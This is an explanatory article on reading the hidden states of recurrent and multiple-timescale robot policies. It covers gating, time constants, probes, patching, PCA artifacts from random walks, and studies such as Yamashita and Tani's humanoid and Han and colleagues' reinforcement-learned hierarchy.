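# Reading the hidden states of recurrent and hierarchical networks to explain learned behaviour

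## Hidden states, hierarchies and what an explanation must show

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use such networks to control robots and simulated bodies, where the right action often depends on something that happened earlier and is no longer in view. The hidden state holds whatever the network retains of the past. Training adjusts the network until it behaves well, but does not label the dozens or hundreds of activations in that state. Reading a hidden state means working out what those activations represent and showing that this interpretation explains what the network does.

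Such a controller is usually called a policy, meaning a trained network that turns observations, and any memory, into actions. *MemoryVAM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction "pick up the red block three times" as an example of a task for which a policy needs memory. Camera frames from the separate repetitions can look almost identical, but the arm should go back for the block after the second lift and stop after the third. On ten simulated tasks that depend on earlier events, a policy given only recent frames succeeded in 5% of attempts on average, while the same policy with a memory of the whole episode succeeded in 42.5%. That memory is a compressed record of past frames rather than a recurrent state, but it meets the same need. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must wipe a microwave door several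 times and, without memory, would keep wiping indefinitely.

If a recurrent policy that chooses actions deterministically receives the same input at two moments but acts differently, the difference must lie in its hidden state. The whole input has to be the same, including joint angles, because a robot can use its own posture in place of memory. *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which an operator hides a block under a cup and the robot must later lift the right one. A policy with only a short window of past frames lifted an empty cup that happened to be beside its displaced arm. It seems to have used the arm's position as a reminder of which cup to lift.

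### The recurrent update

One equation describes the basic mechanism:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the hidden state, and f is a function whose weights come from training. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a policy's action as depending on both the current observation and the hidden state. The same f applies at every step. Any past information that affects the present action but is absent from the current input must therefore have come through h.

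In the simplest version, f takes a weighted sum of the input and the previous state and squashes it with a function such as the hyperbolic tangent. This overwrites the entire state at each step, so old information survives only if the weights keep recreating it. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) add gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step to set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. A GRU holds its memory in h, while an LSTM has a separate cell state c and exposes only part of it as its hidden state h.

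*Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) gives the output of each LSTM unit as h = o × tanh(c), where c is the memory cell and o is the output gate. If c = 2 and o = 0.01, then h is about 0.01. A researcher who recorded only h would conclude that the unit was idle, even though it holds a strong value that may appear in h later. Both h and c pass to the next step, so a full recording of an LSTM's memory includes both.

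### Units with short and long memories

Gates let a network vary how long it holds on to something. An older and simpler device fixes this in advance, unit by unit. A leaky unit has an internal value u that moves part of the way towards its summed input at each step. In slightly different notation, Heinrich and Wermter (2017), in *Interactive natural language acquisition in a multi-modal recurrent neural architecture*, give the update as

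u(t+1) = (1 − 1/T) u(t) + (1/T) × summed input

The summed input includes signals from other units, and T is the time constant. The unit then passes u through a squashing function to produce the activation that other units receive.

*Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model* (Yamashita and Tani, 2008) describes a humanoid robot network with two time constants, T = 5 and T = 70, and a step of 150 milliseconds. At each step, a unit with T = 5 keeps 80% of its value and takes 20% from its new input. With no further input, 0.8 to the power n of the value remains after n steps, so half is gone in about 3 steps, or half a second. A unit with T = 70 keeps 98.6% per step and takes about 48 steps, or seven seconds, to lose half its value. After 48 steps, the T = 5 unit has only about 0.002% of its value left.

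The arithmetic describes a unit in isolation. In a network, two fast units that excite each other can hold a value far longer than either could by itself. A slow unit responds so weakly to any single input (1.4% of it per step when the time constant T is 70) that it may not register a brief event at all. A large T therefore makes a unit a plausible place to look for long-term information, but doesn't show that the unit holds any.

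The GRU's update has the same form, with a gate z in place of 1/T. A unit whose gate is 0.2 behaves for that step like a leaky unit with T = 5, but the gate can change to 0.01 on the next step. A GRU unit therefore has no single time constant, and researchers can find out how long it holds a value only by observing it as the network runs.

### Built-in and learned hierarchies

Researchers call recurrent networks hierarchical for several reasons, and the kind of hierarchy affects what the hidden states look like. One network can contain both fast and slow units, as in Yamashita and Tani's robot. Heinrich and Wermter arrange them in layers, with time constants that increase with distance from the input and output. Every unit updates at every step, but the slow units change only a little each time.

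Stacked recurrent layers work differently. The lower layer receives the input, and the upper layer receives the lower layer's hidden state as its own input:

h₂(t+1) = f₂(h₂(t), h₁(t+1))

Both layers update at every step and may contain the same kinds of unit, so nothing in this design makes the upper layer slow. If the upper layer follows longer stretches of behaviour, it does so as a result of training.

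A designer can also split the controller into modules and run one of them less often. An upper module might pick a target position every 50 steps and hold it, while a lower module issues joint commands on every step. The upper module's state then stays constant for 50 steps before jumping to a new value. The design guarantees this slowness, so finding it in a recording is not a new result. Real controllers often mix these designs.

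In a functional hierarchy, one part of the network handles details and another handles longer stretches of behaviour. A network can have a hierarchical architecture without dividing the work this way. Earlier robot models built the division in, with one module for each motor primitive (a short movement, such as reaching, that recurs in many longer actions) and an upper module that switched between them. Yamashita and Tani object that this design has trouble with similar movements, because the system should put two slightly different reaches in the same module to generalise, but in separate modules to keep them distinct. Their own network has no dedicated modules for primitives, and they relied on training to divide the work between fast and slow units.

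Even so, they did not leave everything to training. They chose the time constants, gave the sensors no direct connection to the slow units, and specified the robot's task only through the slow units' starting values. They acknowledge that the wiring and starting values may have helped the hierarchy emerge, but add that such starting values do not guarantee a hierarchy, because the slow units could still have encoded details of the primitives. Hierarchies can therefore be emergent to different degrees, and a report of one is hard to assess without a list of what the designer fixed.

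### Local and distributed representation

Someone who knows which part of a network to examine must still work out how that part encodes information. In a local representation, each variable has its own unit, whereas in a distributed representation, each variable is encoded across many units and each unit helps encode many variables.

A toy case with two units is enough to see the difference. Suppose a policy has to retain which of two cups hides a block (s = −1 for left, +1 for right) and whether its gripper is empty or full (g = −1 or +1). A local code would set unit A equal to s and unit B equal to g. A distributed code could set A = s + g and B = s − g:

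| Block | Gripper | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | empty | −2 | 0 |
| left | full | 0 | −2 |
| right | empty | 0 | 2 |
| right | full | 2 | 0 |

When A is 0, the block may be on either side, and the same goes for B, so neither unit is "the cup unit". But (A + B)/2 always gives the side exactly. The code also changes the effect of ablation, which means removing or fixing part of a hidden state to see what behaviour is lost. Holding A at zero damages the information about both the cup and the gripper, whereas in the local code it would damage only one of them.

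### Four strengths of claim

Papers on hidden states often report that a network "represents" something. The word covers claims that need very different evidence:

1. The hidden state varies with a variable.
2. The variable is decodable from the hidden state.
3. The network uses the variable.
4. The account predicts what the network will do in new situations.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) similarly sort the meanings of "representation" in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into information, usable information and information in actual use. They decline to rank these because different research projects need different notions. For explaining behaviour, though, a ranking seems right, because a variable with no effect on the actions cannot explain them, however clearly it shows up in a recording.

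**Variation.** A claim of variation is only that the hidden state tends to differ when the variable differs. This standard is easy to meet. As Baker and colleagues point out, a person's heart rate would count as representing their level of excitement. The evidence consists of recordings in which the variable changes while other things stay matched, and a baseline, such as an untrained network, to show what would have appeared anyway.

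*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) is a classic example of why the baseline matters. Elman trained a recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of short sentences built from 29 words. Each word was input as a single active bit, which carried no information about grammar. Elman then recorded the hidden state at every word, averaged the vectors for each of the 29, and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had already run cluster analyses on hidden states two years earlier, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988). In a footnote, Elman credits Tony Plate with a warning about this method. A hidden state depends on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same kinds of word, so their averages would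 be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. The remedy is to cluster the individual occurrences and check that each word's occurrences still lie closest to one another.

**Decodability.** A variable is decodable if a probe, a small model trained for the purpose, can predict it from the hidden state. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on runs not used in training. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) makes explicit that the claim is always relative to a family of probes and a tolerated error. A nonlinear probe may recover a variable that a linear one cannot. The state can also carry information that is too weak for any probe to predict the variable accurately. If the state's only trace of the cup is one number that agrees with the block's true side 55% of the time, the state carries about 0.007 bits of information about the cup, but no probe can be right more than 55% of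 the time.

A probe can also predict a variable well when the hidden state encodes only something correlated with it. In the task of lifting a block three times, the number of completed lifts rises as time passes, so a probe trained to predict the count could score well on a state that encodes only elapsed time. Varying the arm's speed between runs would help to separate the count from elapsed time.

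A network uses stored information if changing that information changes its behaviour in the predicted way. No probe can establish this, so the researcher has to intervene by ablation or patching. Patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with that from another run or moment. In the lifting task, the researcher could wait until the robot has finished its second lift, then patch in the state from after its first. If the state holds a count that the policy uses, the robot should lift the block four times in all.

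Probes can decode information from a part of a network that does not affect the output, and a part can affect the output even when probes decode little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in vision networks trained to count objects, though these were transformers rather than recurrent networks. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions that correspond to the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same kind of position flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. So a failed probe does not show that a part of the network is unused, and the four claims do not form a sequence in which each includes the one before.

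An intervention needs to change behaviour in the predicted way, because an effect alone doesn't show what a component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate causal relevance, meaning that changing a component has some effect, from causal role, meaning what the component actually does. They cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but a permanent lesion there causes only a passing deficit, because the sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. Ablating part of a network can impair its performance for similar reasons. To support a claim about role, researchers need to predict beforehand which quantities should change, when, and which should stay the same. If a robot makes one extra lift after a patch and otherwise behaves normally, that is much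 better evidence for a counter than if it drops the block, which shows only that the patch had some effect.

Strictly, the result of even a clean intervention holds only for the conditions tested. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence of association, which is all that a probe provides, from evidence of intervention. They ask separately when conclusions from either kind of evidence carry over to other conditions. They mention ablations that suppress a behaviour on the test set, although the supposed mechanism proves brittle when the inputs change.

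Patching the state back to an earlier moment could produce an extra lift whether the policy counts lifts or tracks elapsed time, because the patch would turn back either a count or a clock. A ten-second pause in the middle of the task can distinguish the two accounts, since a policy that counts should still make three lifts, while one that relies on elapsed time should stop early. The evidence for this strongest claim is a correct prediction of this kind, recorded before the run and tested under conditions that played no part in forming the account.

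Patching can take the same test further. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of language models, moves an activation from one prompt into a matched prompt that calls for a different computation. The transfer counts as a success only if it shifts the answer towards the original computation more than control activations do. The equivalent for the robot would be to copy the state after two lifts of a red block into a run where the robot has not yet lifted a blue one. If the counter account is correct, the robot should then lift the blue block only once. Hu and colleagues would also repeat such tests on networks trained from different random starting weights, since the units that hold the count may well differ between networks even if the counting does not.

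## Recording hidden states and mapping them

Later analysis cannot make up for a badly chosen set of runs. If a robot always lifts a block from the same spot, the action and the position never vary separately, and researchers cannot tell from the recording which of them an activation follows. They therefore have to decide which explanations to compare before recording, and choose runs in which those explanations predict different activations.

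### Choosing the runs and the log

The standard design is a grid of actions and object positions. Running one action at several positions shows how the hidden state changes with position, and running several actions at one position shows how it changes with the action. Yamashita and Tani's humanoid robot performed 21 combinations of behaviour and position. Twenty came from four behaviours on a cube, each at five positions on a workbench. The other was hand clapping, with the cube always in the middle because clapping does not involve it.

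Each combination needs several repeats if the robot, simulator or network is noisy, because a difference between two positions means little if two runs at the same position differ just as much. Order and timing should also vary. Otherwise the researcher cannot tell whether the hidden state reflects the stage of the task or elapsed time. The count of lifts in the previous section had the same problem.

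Along with the activations, the researcher needs to record the complete input, the action and the true state of the world at every step (where the block is, even when the camera cannot see it). The times of events such as a grasp or a release are also needed to line up runs, which rarely last equally long. With the inputs and the initial hidden state, the researcher can recompute every later activation from the update equation to check the recording, or rerun the network with one thing changed.

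Recomputing hidden states from a log works only if the log includes any random numbers the network draws. The network in *Self-Organization of Action Hierarchy and Compositionality by Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Doya and Tani, 2019) adds fresh noise to each unit's internal value before applying the activation function, so the same inputs produce different activations each time.

### From activations to a map

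A hidden state with 60 units is a point in 60 dimensions, which nobody can plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of such points varies most, and so offers a flat view of them. It takes four steps:

1. Stack the recordings into a table with one row per time step of every run and one column per unit.
2. Subtract each column's mean, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
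3. Find the direction along which the points spread out most. This is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining spread, at right angles to all the earlier ones.
4. Project every row onto two or three of these directions and plot the result.

If X is the centred table with n rows, the principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix XᵀX/n. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its component, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the total variance.

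The two-unit policy from the previous section shows what a plot of the first principal component can miss. The policy stored the side of a hidden block (s) and the state of the gripper (g), each as −1 or +1. Suppose the gripper signal is three times as strong as the block signal, so A = s + 3g and B = s − 3g. Over the four combinations of s and g, the variance is 18 along the direction A − B and 2 along A + B. The first component therefore accounts for 90% of the variance and depends only on the gripper. Someone who plotted it alone might conclude that the policy no longer stored the block's side, although the second component gives it exactly. If the two signals were equally strong, every direction would have the same variance, and PCA would return an arbitrary pair of axes.

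On the finished plot, each run is a line with one point per time step. Widely spaced points mean the state is changing quickly. Lines that cross on the page may be far apart in the dimensions left out. A closed loop means the state came back to roughly the same place in the plane. The loop may be a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that nearby states return to, but an undisturbed run is not enough to establish this. Two groups of runs are comparable only on axes fitted to both together, since separate fits produce different axes.

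PCA also ignores which run each row came from, so a single component can mix time, action and position. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) met this problem in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, using recordings of 832 neurons from monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip. The first six components accounted for 69% of the variance but mixed the vibration's frequency with the monkey's decision.

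Their remedy averages hidden states over a grid of conditions, such as a robot's positions and actions. The average over all runs at each time step gives the part of the hidden state that depends only on time. After subtracting it, the researcher averages over positions to get the part that depends on the action, and over actions to get the part that depends on position. The remainder is the interaction between position and action, plus noise. If every combination has the same number of runs, the variances of these parts add up to the total variance, so the researcher can report what percentage of the total comes from position. The full method then looks for the directions that best reconstruct each part separately.

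### Five behaviours at five positions

In Yamashita and Tani's experiment, a person first guided the robot's hands through each behaviour. The robot moved the cube up and down, left and right, or backward and forward, three times each. It also touched the cube with one hand and clapped three times. The network learned to predict the next joint angles and the cube's next direction from the current ones. During a run, the predicted joint angles served as motor commands. The network had 100 input-output units, 60 fast units with a time constant of 5, and 20 slow units with a time constant of 70.

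Four of the five networks, each trained from different random weights, reproduced every behaviour at every position. The fifth scored 95.24%, which corresponds to 20 successes out of 21, and the mean was 99.05%. The robot had practised at all five positions, so the score shows that it could cope with real friction and unsteady sensors, but not that it could handle new positions.

Yamashita and Tani then ran PCA separately on the fast and the slow units. When the robot repeated a movement, the activity of the fast units traced a closed curve. Moving the cube along the bench shifted the curve but left its shape much the same. The activity of the slow units traced a path without loops, which was nearly the same for a given behaviour wherever the cube was. This activity drifted gradually, changing when the robot switched movements, such as from lifting the cube to returning home. Yamashita and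 Tani concluded that the fast units represented motor primitives and the slow units represented their sequence.

In every analysis, the first three components each held about 15% of the variance, and Yamashita and Tani plotted the first and third because these were the easiest to read. The published maps therefore show about 30% of the variance. Because the three shares are nearly equal, the exact directions of the axes mean little. Yamashita and Tani describe the slow units' variation with position as "very little" but give no percentage, and the plot would not have shown a modest position signal in the other 70%.

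### Retraining and changing the time constants

If the fast units hold the movements and the slow units hold their order, the network should be able to learn new sequences without changing the connections among the fast units. Yamashita and Tani tested this with two new sequences. In one, the robot moved the cube up and down three times and then left and right three times. In the other, it moved the cube backward and forward three times and then touched it with one hand. They gave the slow units new starting values and retrained only the connections between slow and fast units, in both directions. The robot performed both sequences perfectly at every position, and the fast units' loops for the familiar movements kept their shape.

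The retraining is better evidence than the map that the movements are stored in the fast units. The fast units' connections with each other and with the inputs and outputs did not change, and they were still sufficient for the familiar movements. But the retraining also changed the signals that the fast units received from the slow ones, so it did affect the fast units' activity. A useful control would be to teach the robot an unfamiliar movement by retraining the same connections. If the movements are stored in the fast units, this should be much harder than teaching it to perform old movements in a new order.

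Yamashita and Tani also varied the slow units' time constant while keeping the fast units' at 5, and trained five networks at each setting. Learning error on the basic behaviours was significantly higher when the slow time constant was equal to the fast one or only twice as large. Equal time constants also led to significantly higher error on the new sequences, where the gap looked larger. Ratios of 5 and above worked well. They suggest that a ratio of 5 may match how many times longer a whole behaviour lasts than one of its movements.

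Lowering the slow time constant to 5, however, removes both the difference between the groups and the only units with a long memory of their own, so either change could explain the higher error. Error also measures performance, and a network can learn badly for reasons unrelated to how it divides the work. Yamashita and Tani do not report maps for the networks with equal time constants.

### What the design supplied

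The experimenters gave the slow units a different starting value for each behaviour, with the values as far apart as possible, and kept each behaviour's value the same across all five cube positions. The fast units always started from zero. So at the first step, the slow units distinguished the behaviours perfectly and carried no information about cube position, whatever the network had learned.

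The lack of loops in the slow units is also due in large part to the network's design. Suppose that a movement repeats every 20 steps, or three seconds. A leaky unit with a time constant of 5 passes on about 58% of the rhythm's amplitude, while one with a time constant of 70 passes on about 5%. Slow units would therefore barely respond to the repetitions even in an untrained network.

The slow units varied little with position, and their slowness does not explain this. A slow unit can accumulate a constant signal, and the cube's place on the bench stays roughly constant for much of a run. The slow units had no direct sensory input, but position could have reached them through the fast units, and in the plotted components it mostly did not. The designers did not build in the timing of the switches either. They set where the slow units' path began, but training had to produce a path that reached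 the right region when the third lift was over. These two findings are the best evidence in the maps for a learned division of labour, although the shared starting values may have made the first easier for training to produce.

A network can also learn its starting values. Heinrich and Wermter describe a method in which training adjusts each starting value along with the weights. Yamashita and Tani mention a related study by their own group in which the learned values for one behaviour ended up close together, as the hand-set values had been by design. This makes it less likely that the hierarchy depended on the experimenters' choice. However, Heinrich and Wermter also discuss a network by Hinoshita and colleagues that broke sentences down into words and letters across its timescales. Each sentence needed its own trained starting value, so the researchers could not test the network on new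 sentences.

### A hierarchy learned by reinforcement

Han and colleagues used neither demonstrations nor informative starting values. Their simulated two-wheeled robot learned by trial and error, and all hidden states started at zero. It had to visit a red, a green and a blue target in that order, with the robot and targets placed at random in each episode. It received a reward on reaching each target in the correct order. Its sensors gave the distance and angle to every target and the current reward, but nothing indicated which target came next.

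The network's lower level had 100 units with a time constant of 2, and its upper level had 50 units with a time constant of 8. As in the earlier design, only the lower level received the sensor values, and only the lower level drove the wheels. Han and colleagues also trained each level to predict future reward, over roughly 12 steps for the lower level and roughly 50 for the upper.

After training, the robot finished within the 50-step limit for success in more than 95% of episodes on average. Without input, a single upper-level unit would lose about 90% of its value in 17 steps, a third of that limit. To retain information about the current target for longer, the network must have sustained it through its connections or refreshed it from its inputs.

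PCA of ten episodes from one trained network gave a result much like the humanoid's. The upper level followed a similar path each time, passing through separate regions for red, green and blue, while the lower level's paths varied with the layout of the targets. Han and colleagues also compared activity between episodes during the approach to each target, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. The average was 0.95 for the upper level and 0.81 for the lower.

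That gap needs to be compared with a baseline from an untrained network with the same time constants. Slow units smooth out the differences between episodes whether or not they have learned anything, so the untrained network might show some of the gap too. The targets also came in a fixed order, with red always early and blue late, so a state that merely drifted with time would also pass through three regions in order. Time alone could not have guided the robot very well, because the random layouts changed how long each leg took, but the map alone does not rule out such a drift.

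The relearning experiments do not depend on the map. After 12,000 episodes on the original target order, Han and colleagues changed it to green, blue, red and then to blue, green, red, with 3,000 episodes for each. The two-level network learned the new orders much faster than it had learned the first. A single-layer LSTM with a similar number of parameters did very well on the original order but fell behind on the later ones. Han and colleagues attribute this to the single layer mixing steering skill with target order. The LSTM also had only one reward horizon, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having two levels. In another run, they froze the lower level's weights before the third order, and the two-level network still learned it effectively. This resembles the humanoid's retraining, except that here nobody had chosen starting values for the upper level.

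They also intervened on the states directly. In one randomly chosen network, they averaged the upper-level state at the midpoint of each leg, then held the upper level at one of these averages for a whole episode. The robot drove to the corresponding target from different starting places and in different layouts. The lower level was still steering by its sensors, so the upper state determined the destination but not the route. This shows that the network used the upper level's state in the predicted way, though they examined only one network.

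Finally, Han and colleagues swapped the two time constants, which made performance considerably worse. Giving both levels intermediate values also made it worse than in the original setting. This second comparison helps address the doubt about Yamashita and Tani's test, because it removes the difference between the levels without making every unit fast. The reward horizons also contributed. Swapping them reduced performance, and when the upper level had no reward prediction of its own, its similarity score fell from 0.95 to 0.88. Reinforcement learning produced the division of labour here, but the network's designers had already given the upper level a longer memory, a longer horizon and no direct contact with the environment.

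### Curves and loops that PCA can create

Smooth, orderly paths like these look meaningful, but PCA tends to draw them for almost anything that changes gradually, including noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the extreme case. In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step. They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of vectors. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the share of variance in component k is

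share(k) = 6 / (π²k²)

In a pure random walk, the first principal component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for another 15%. A researcher who found those numbers in a 1,000-unit network might easily report that its activity was "essentially two-dimensional".

Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost always at right angles to one another, so a random walk hardly ever doubles back, and the squared distance between two of its points depends only on the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape. Over a walk of n steps, principal component k at step t follows the wave cos(πkt/n), which is half a cycle for the first component and a full cycle for the second. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself to form a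 loop. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to these Lissajous curves.

They also analysed a walk with a constant pull towards the centre:

x(t) = (1 − α) x(t−1) + noise

With α = 1/T, this is a leaky unit that receives only noise. At first the pull has little effect and the state moves like a free random walk, but after on the order of T steps the pull balances the noise. For the humanoid's slow units that takes about ten seconds, so slow units fed only noise could produce a clean curve for much of a short recording. Fast units would stop doing so in under a second.

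This has misled people who study neural networks. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its author and a colleague saw such curves in the output of a sampling algorithm and decided that the algorithm must have a hidden bias. The author had also seen similar curves in plots of activations from successive layers. People had interpreted them as two behaviours, one that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and fades, but a random walk produces the same pair of curves.

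Loops can also arise without any noise. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that very different datasets can yield similar components for this reason. Suppose that every unit's activity rises and falls once, with slightly different delays. Each unit's activity is then approximately a mixture of the average bump and the slope of that bump, and PCA picks out those two patterns. The bump goes from zero up to its peak and back to zero, while its slope is first positive and then negative. Plotted against each other, they make a closed loop, even though each unit's activity rose and fell only once.

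Principal components alone can also miss obvious structure. Dyer and Kording show a plain cloud of points and a line drawing of a dinosaur that have the same principal components. A comment under *the purposeful drunkard* adds that if a process does develop in stages, the turning points of the curves in a PCA plot can line up with those stages, so a parabola in the plot doesn't prove that the data are meaningless.

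The control is to run the same analysis on artificial data that share the recording's smoothness but lack the structure in question. *Monte Carlo SSA*, a paper on detecting oscillations in climate and geophysical records, tests an apparent oscillation against "colored noise", whose strength varies with frequency, because a test against completely irregular noise is too easy to pass. Another comment under the forum post suggests shuffling the data to break up its correlations and repeating the PCA. If that means shuffling the time steps of hidden states, the test becomes too easy in the same way, because shuffling destroys the smoothness and even a random walk would then look significant. Shuffling the changes from one step to the next and adding them up again is better, because it gives a random walk with the same step sizes. If the recording's curve and variance shares look like those of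 many such walks, the plot is no evidence of a learned pattern.

A second check is to fit the axes on half of the runs and project the other half onto them. If the activity is a random walk in 60 equally noisy units, two axes fitted to one run will capture roughly three quarters of that run's variance but on average only 2/60, or about 3%, of another run's. A pattern that comes from the task should reappear on the same axes.

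Random drift is an implausible explanation for the humanoid's fast-unit loops, because independent noise would not keep producing similar loops that shift with the cube's position. But the loops may simply reflect the robot's body. The joint angles went through a cycle on every lift, the cycle shifted when the cube moved, and the fast units received those angles as input. A network with random connections might turn that input into similar loops. However, Yamashita and Tani's trained networks also reproduced the behaviours when their own predictions replaced the sensor input, so they could generate the rhythm without a moving arm. To find out how much of the map came from training, a researcher could feed the robot's recorded sensor values into an untrained network with the same time constants and plot its fast units in the same way.

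## Decoding what the network has stored

A PCA map can miss a variable that matters to the task but accounts for little of the variation in the activations, such as the side of the hidden block in the two-unit policy. A probe avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the variable first, then trains the probe to predict it from any pattern in the activations, however faint.

### Training a probe

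The simplest probe for a yes-or-no variable takes a weighted sum of the activations:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the recorded hidden state, the weights w and the offset b come from training the probe, and σ turns the sum into a probability. For a quantity such as the height of the ground, the probe outputs the sum itself. Researchers often fit this version by ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that a probe with hundreds of them is less likely to fit noise. They usually score it by R², which is 1 for exact predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always predicting the test-set average.

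The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a variable, vary it between runs and log its true value.
2. Assign each environment as a whole to either the training set or the test set.
3. Freeze the policy's weights, run it in every environment and save the hidden states.
4. Train the probe on the training environments, holding some back to choose settings such as the ridge penalty.
5. Score the probe on the test environments and compare the result with baselines.

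Splitting the data by time step instead gives far more examples, but it can inflate the probe's test accuracy. Suppose each simulated environment has its own cube size, which stays fixed for a run of 120 steps. The hidden states at steps 60 and 61 are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a flexible probe can identify the run and repeat its label without having learned how the network encodes size. It would then fail on a cube that wasn't in the training data.

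### Baselines

A probe's accuracy of 80% means little without a baseline. The lowest baseline is chance, the accuracy of a probe that ignores the hidden state and always gives the most common answer. If a foot is on the ground 70% of the time, a probe that always answers "on the ground" is 70% accurate.

Training the same kind of probe on the current observation shows whether memory is involved. If it does as well as the probe on the hidden state, the network may only be passing on its current sensor readings. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that largely rules this out. A simulated robot had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house, sensing only its own position and heading. A linear probe on the LSTM's h and c detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, against 50% for random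 guessing. Ten of the 3,072 activations were enough for 96%. The robot had no collision sensor, so detecting a collision required comparing its current position with the previous one and the intended move.

Comparing a probe's score on the trained network with its score on an untrained one shows how much of the score comes from learning, since even random weights mix recent inputs into the hidden state. For the blind robot, a random LSTM would carry traces of the last two positions, and a probe might detect some collisions from those alone.

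A network trained for another purpose can also serve as a reference. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* gives an example from robot arms.

The probes in this 2026 paper predicted physical positions from the internal vectors of a model trained on manipulation tasks, with whole episodes held out for testing. On one task, they located the robot's gripper to within 34 mm and the object to within 30 mm. Probes on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained only on ordinary photographs, located them to within 29 mm and 30 mm from the same camera images. The manipulation model's vectors retained the positions, but they were just as easy to read from generic image features, so the scores are no evidence that the model learned a special code for them.

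### How many environments a probe needs

Luck also produces scores above chance. On a balanced yes-or-no question with 200 test environments, the standard error of a guessing probe's accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. A score of 55% is 1.4 standard errors above chance, and a probe that has learned nothing will do at least that well in about 9% of tests. A researcher who probes four variables at four moments should expect one or two of the 16 scores to reach 55% by luck. So 55% shows nothing here, while 80%, at more than eight standard errors above chance, clearly does. With 900 environments, 55% would be three standard errors above chance and worth taking seriously.

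This calculation would be wrong if it counted time steps as separate tests. Fifty steps from each of the 200 environments give 10,000 predictions and an apparent standard error of half a point, which makes 55% look like overwhelming evidence. But if the cube's size never changes during a run, all fifty predictions from that run are about the same cube, so the sample size is still 200.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

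A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, whereas a probe with its own hidden layer can combine them nonlinearly. For example, the two-unit policy from the first section stored the block's side s and the gripper's state g as A = s + g and B = s − g. A linear probe can recover either s or g, but it can't detect whether they are equal. They are equal when (A, B) is (2, 0) or (−2, 0) and unequal when it is (0, 2) or (0, −2), and no straight line separates the two pairs. A nonlinear probe can learn to check whether A is further from zero than B. The hidden state contains the information needed for this comparison, but the probe does the comparing, and the policy may never have compared s with g.

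Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

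| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved the score on the real task by a tenth of a point and memorised random labels almost as well. Shrinking it to 10 units removed much of its capacity to memorise, with almost no loss on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and was the usual way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

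This control needs some adapting for robots. If each environment gets a random label and the test environments are new, memorising labels won't help the probe, and it will score at chance however powerful it is. The labels have to depend on something that recurs in both the training and test environments, such as the time step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this to positions in a language model's chain of reasoning. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.

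The shuffled control is useful for the task of lifting a block three times, because a probe for the number of lifts might only be decoding elapsed time. After 12 seconds, for example, some robots might have finished two lifts and slower ones only one. A probe trained on shuffled labels can still learn that counts tend to be higher later on, but not which robots are ahead at 12 seconds. If the real probe does no better than the shuffled one, it is probably decoding elapsed time.

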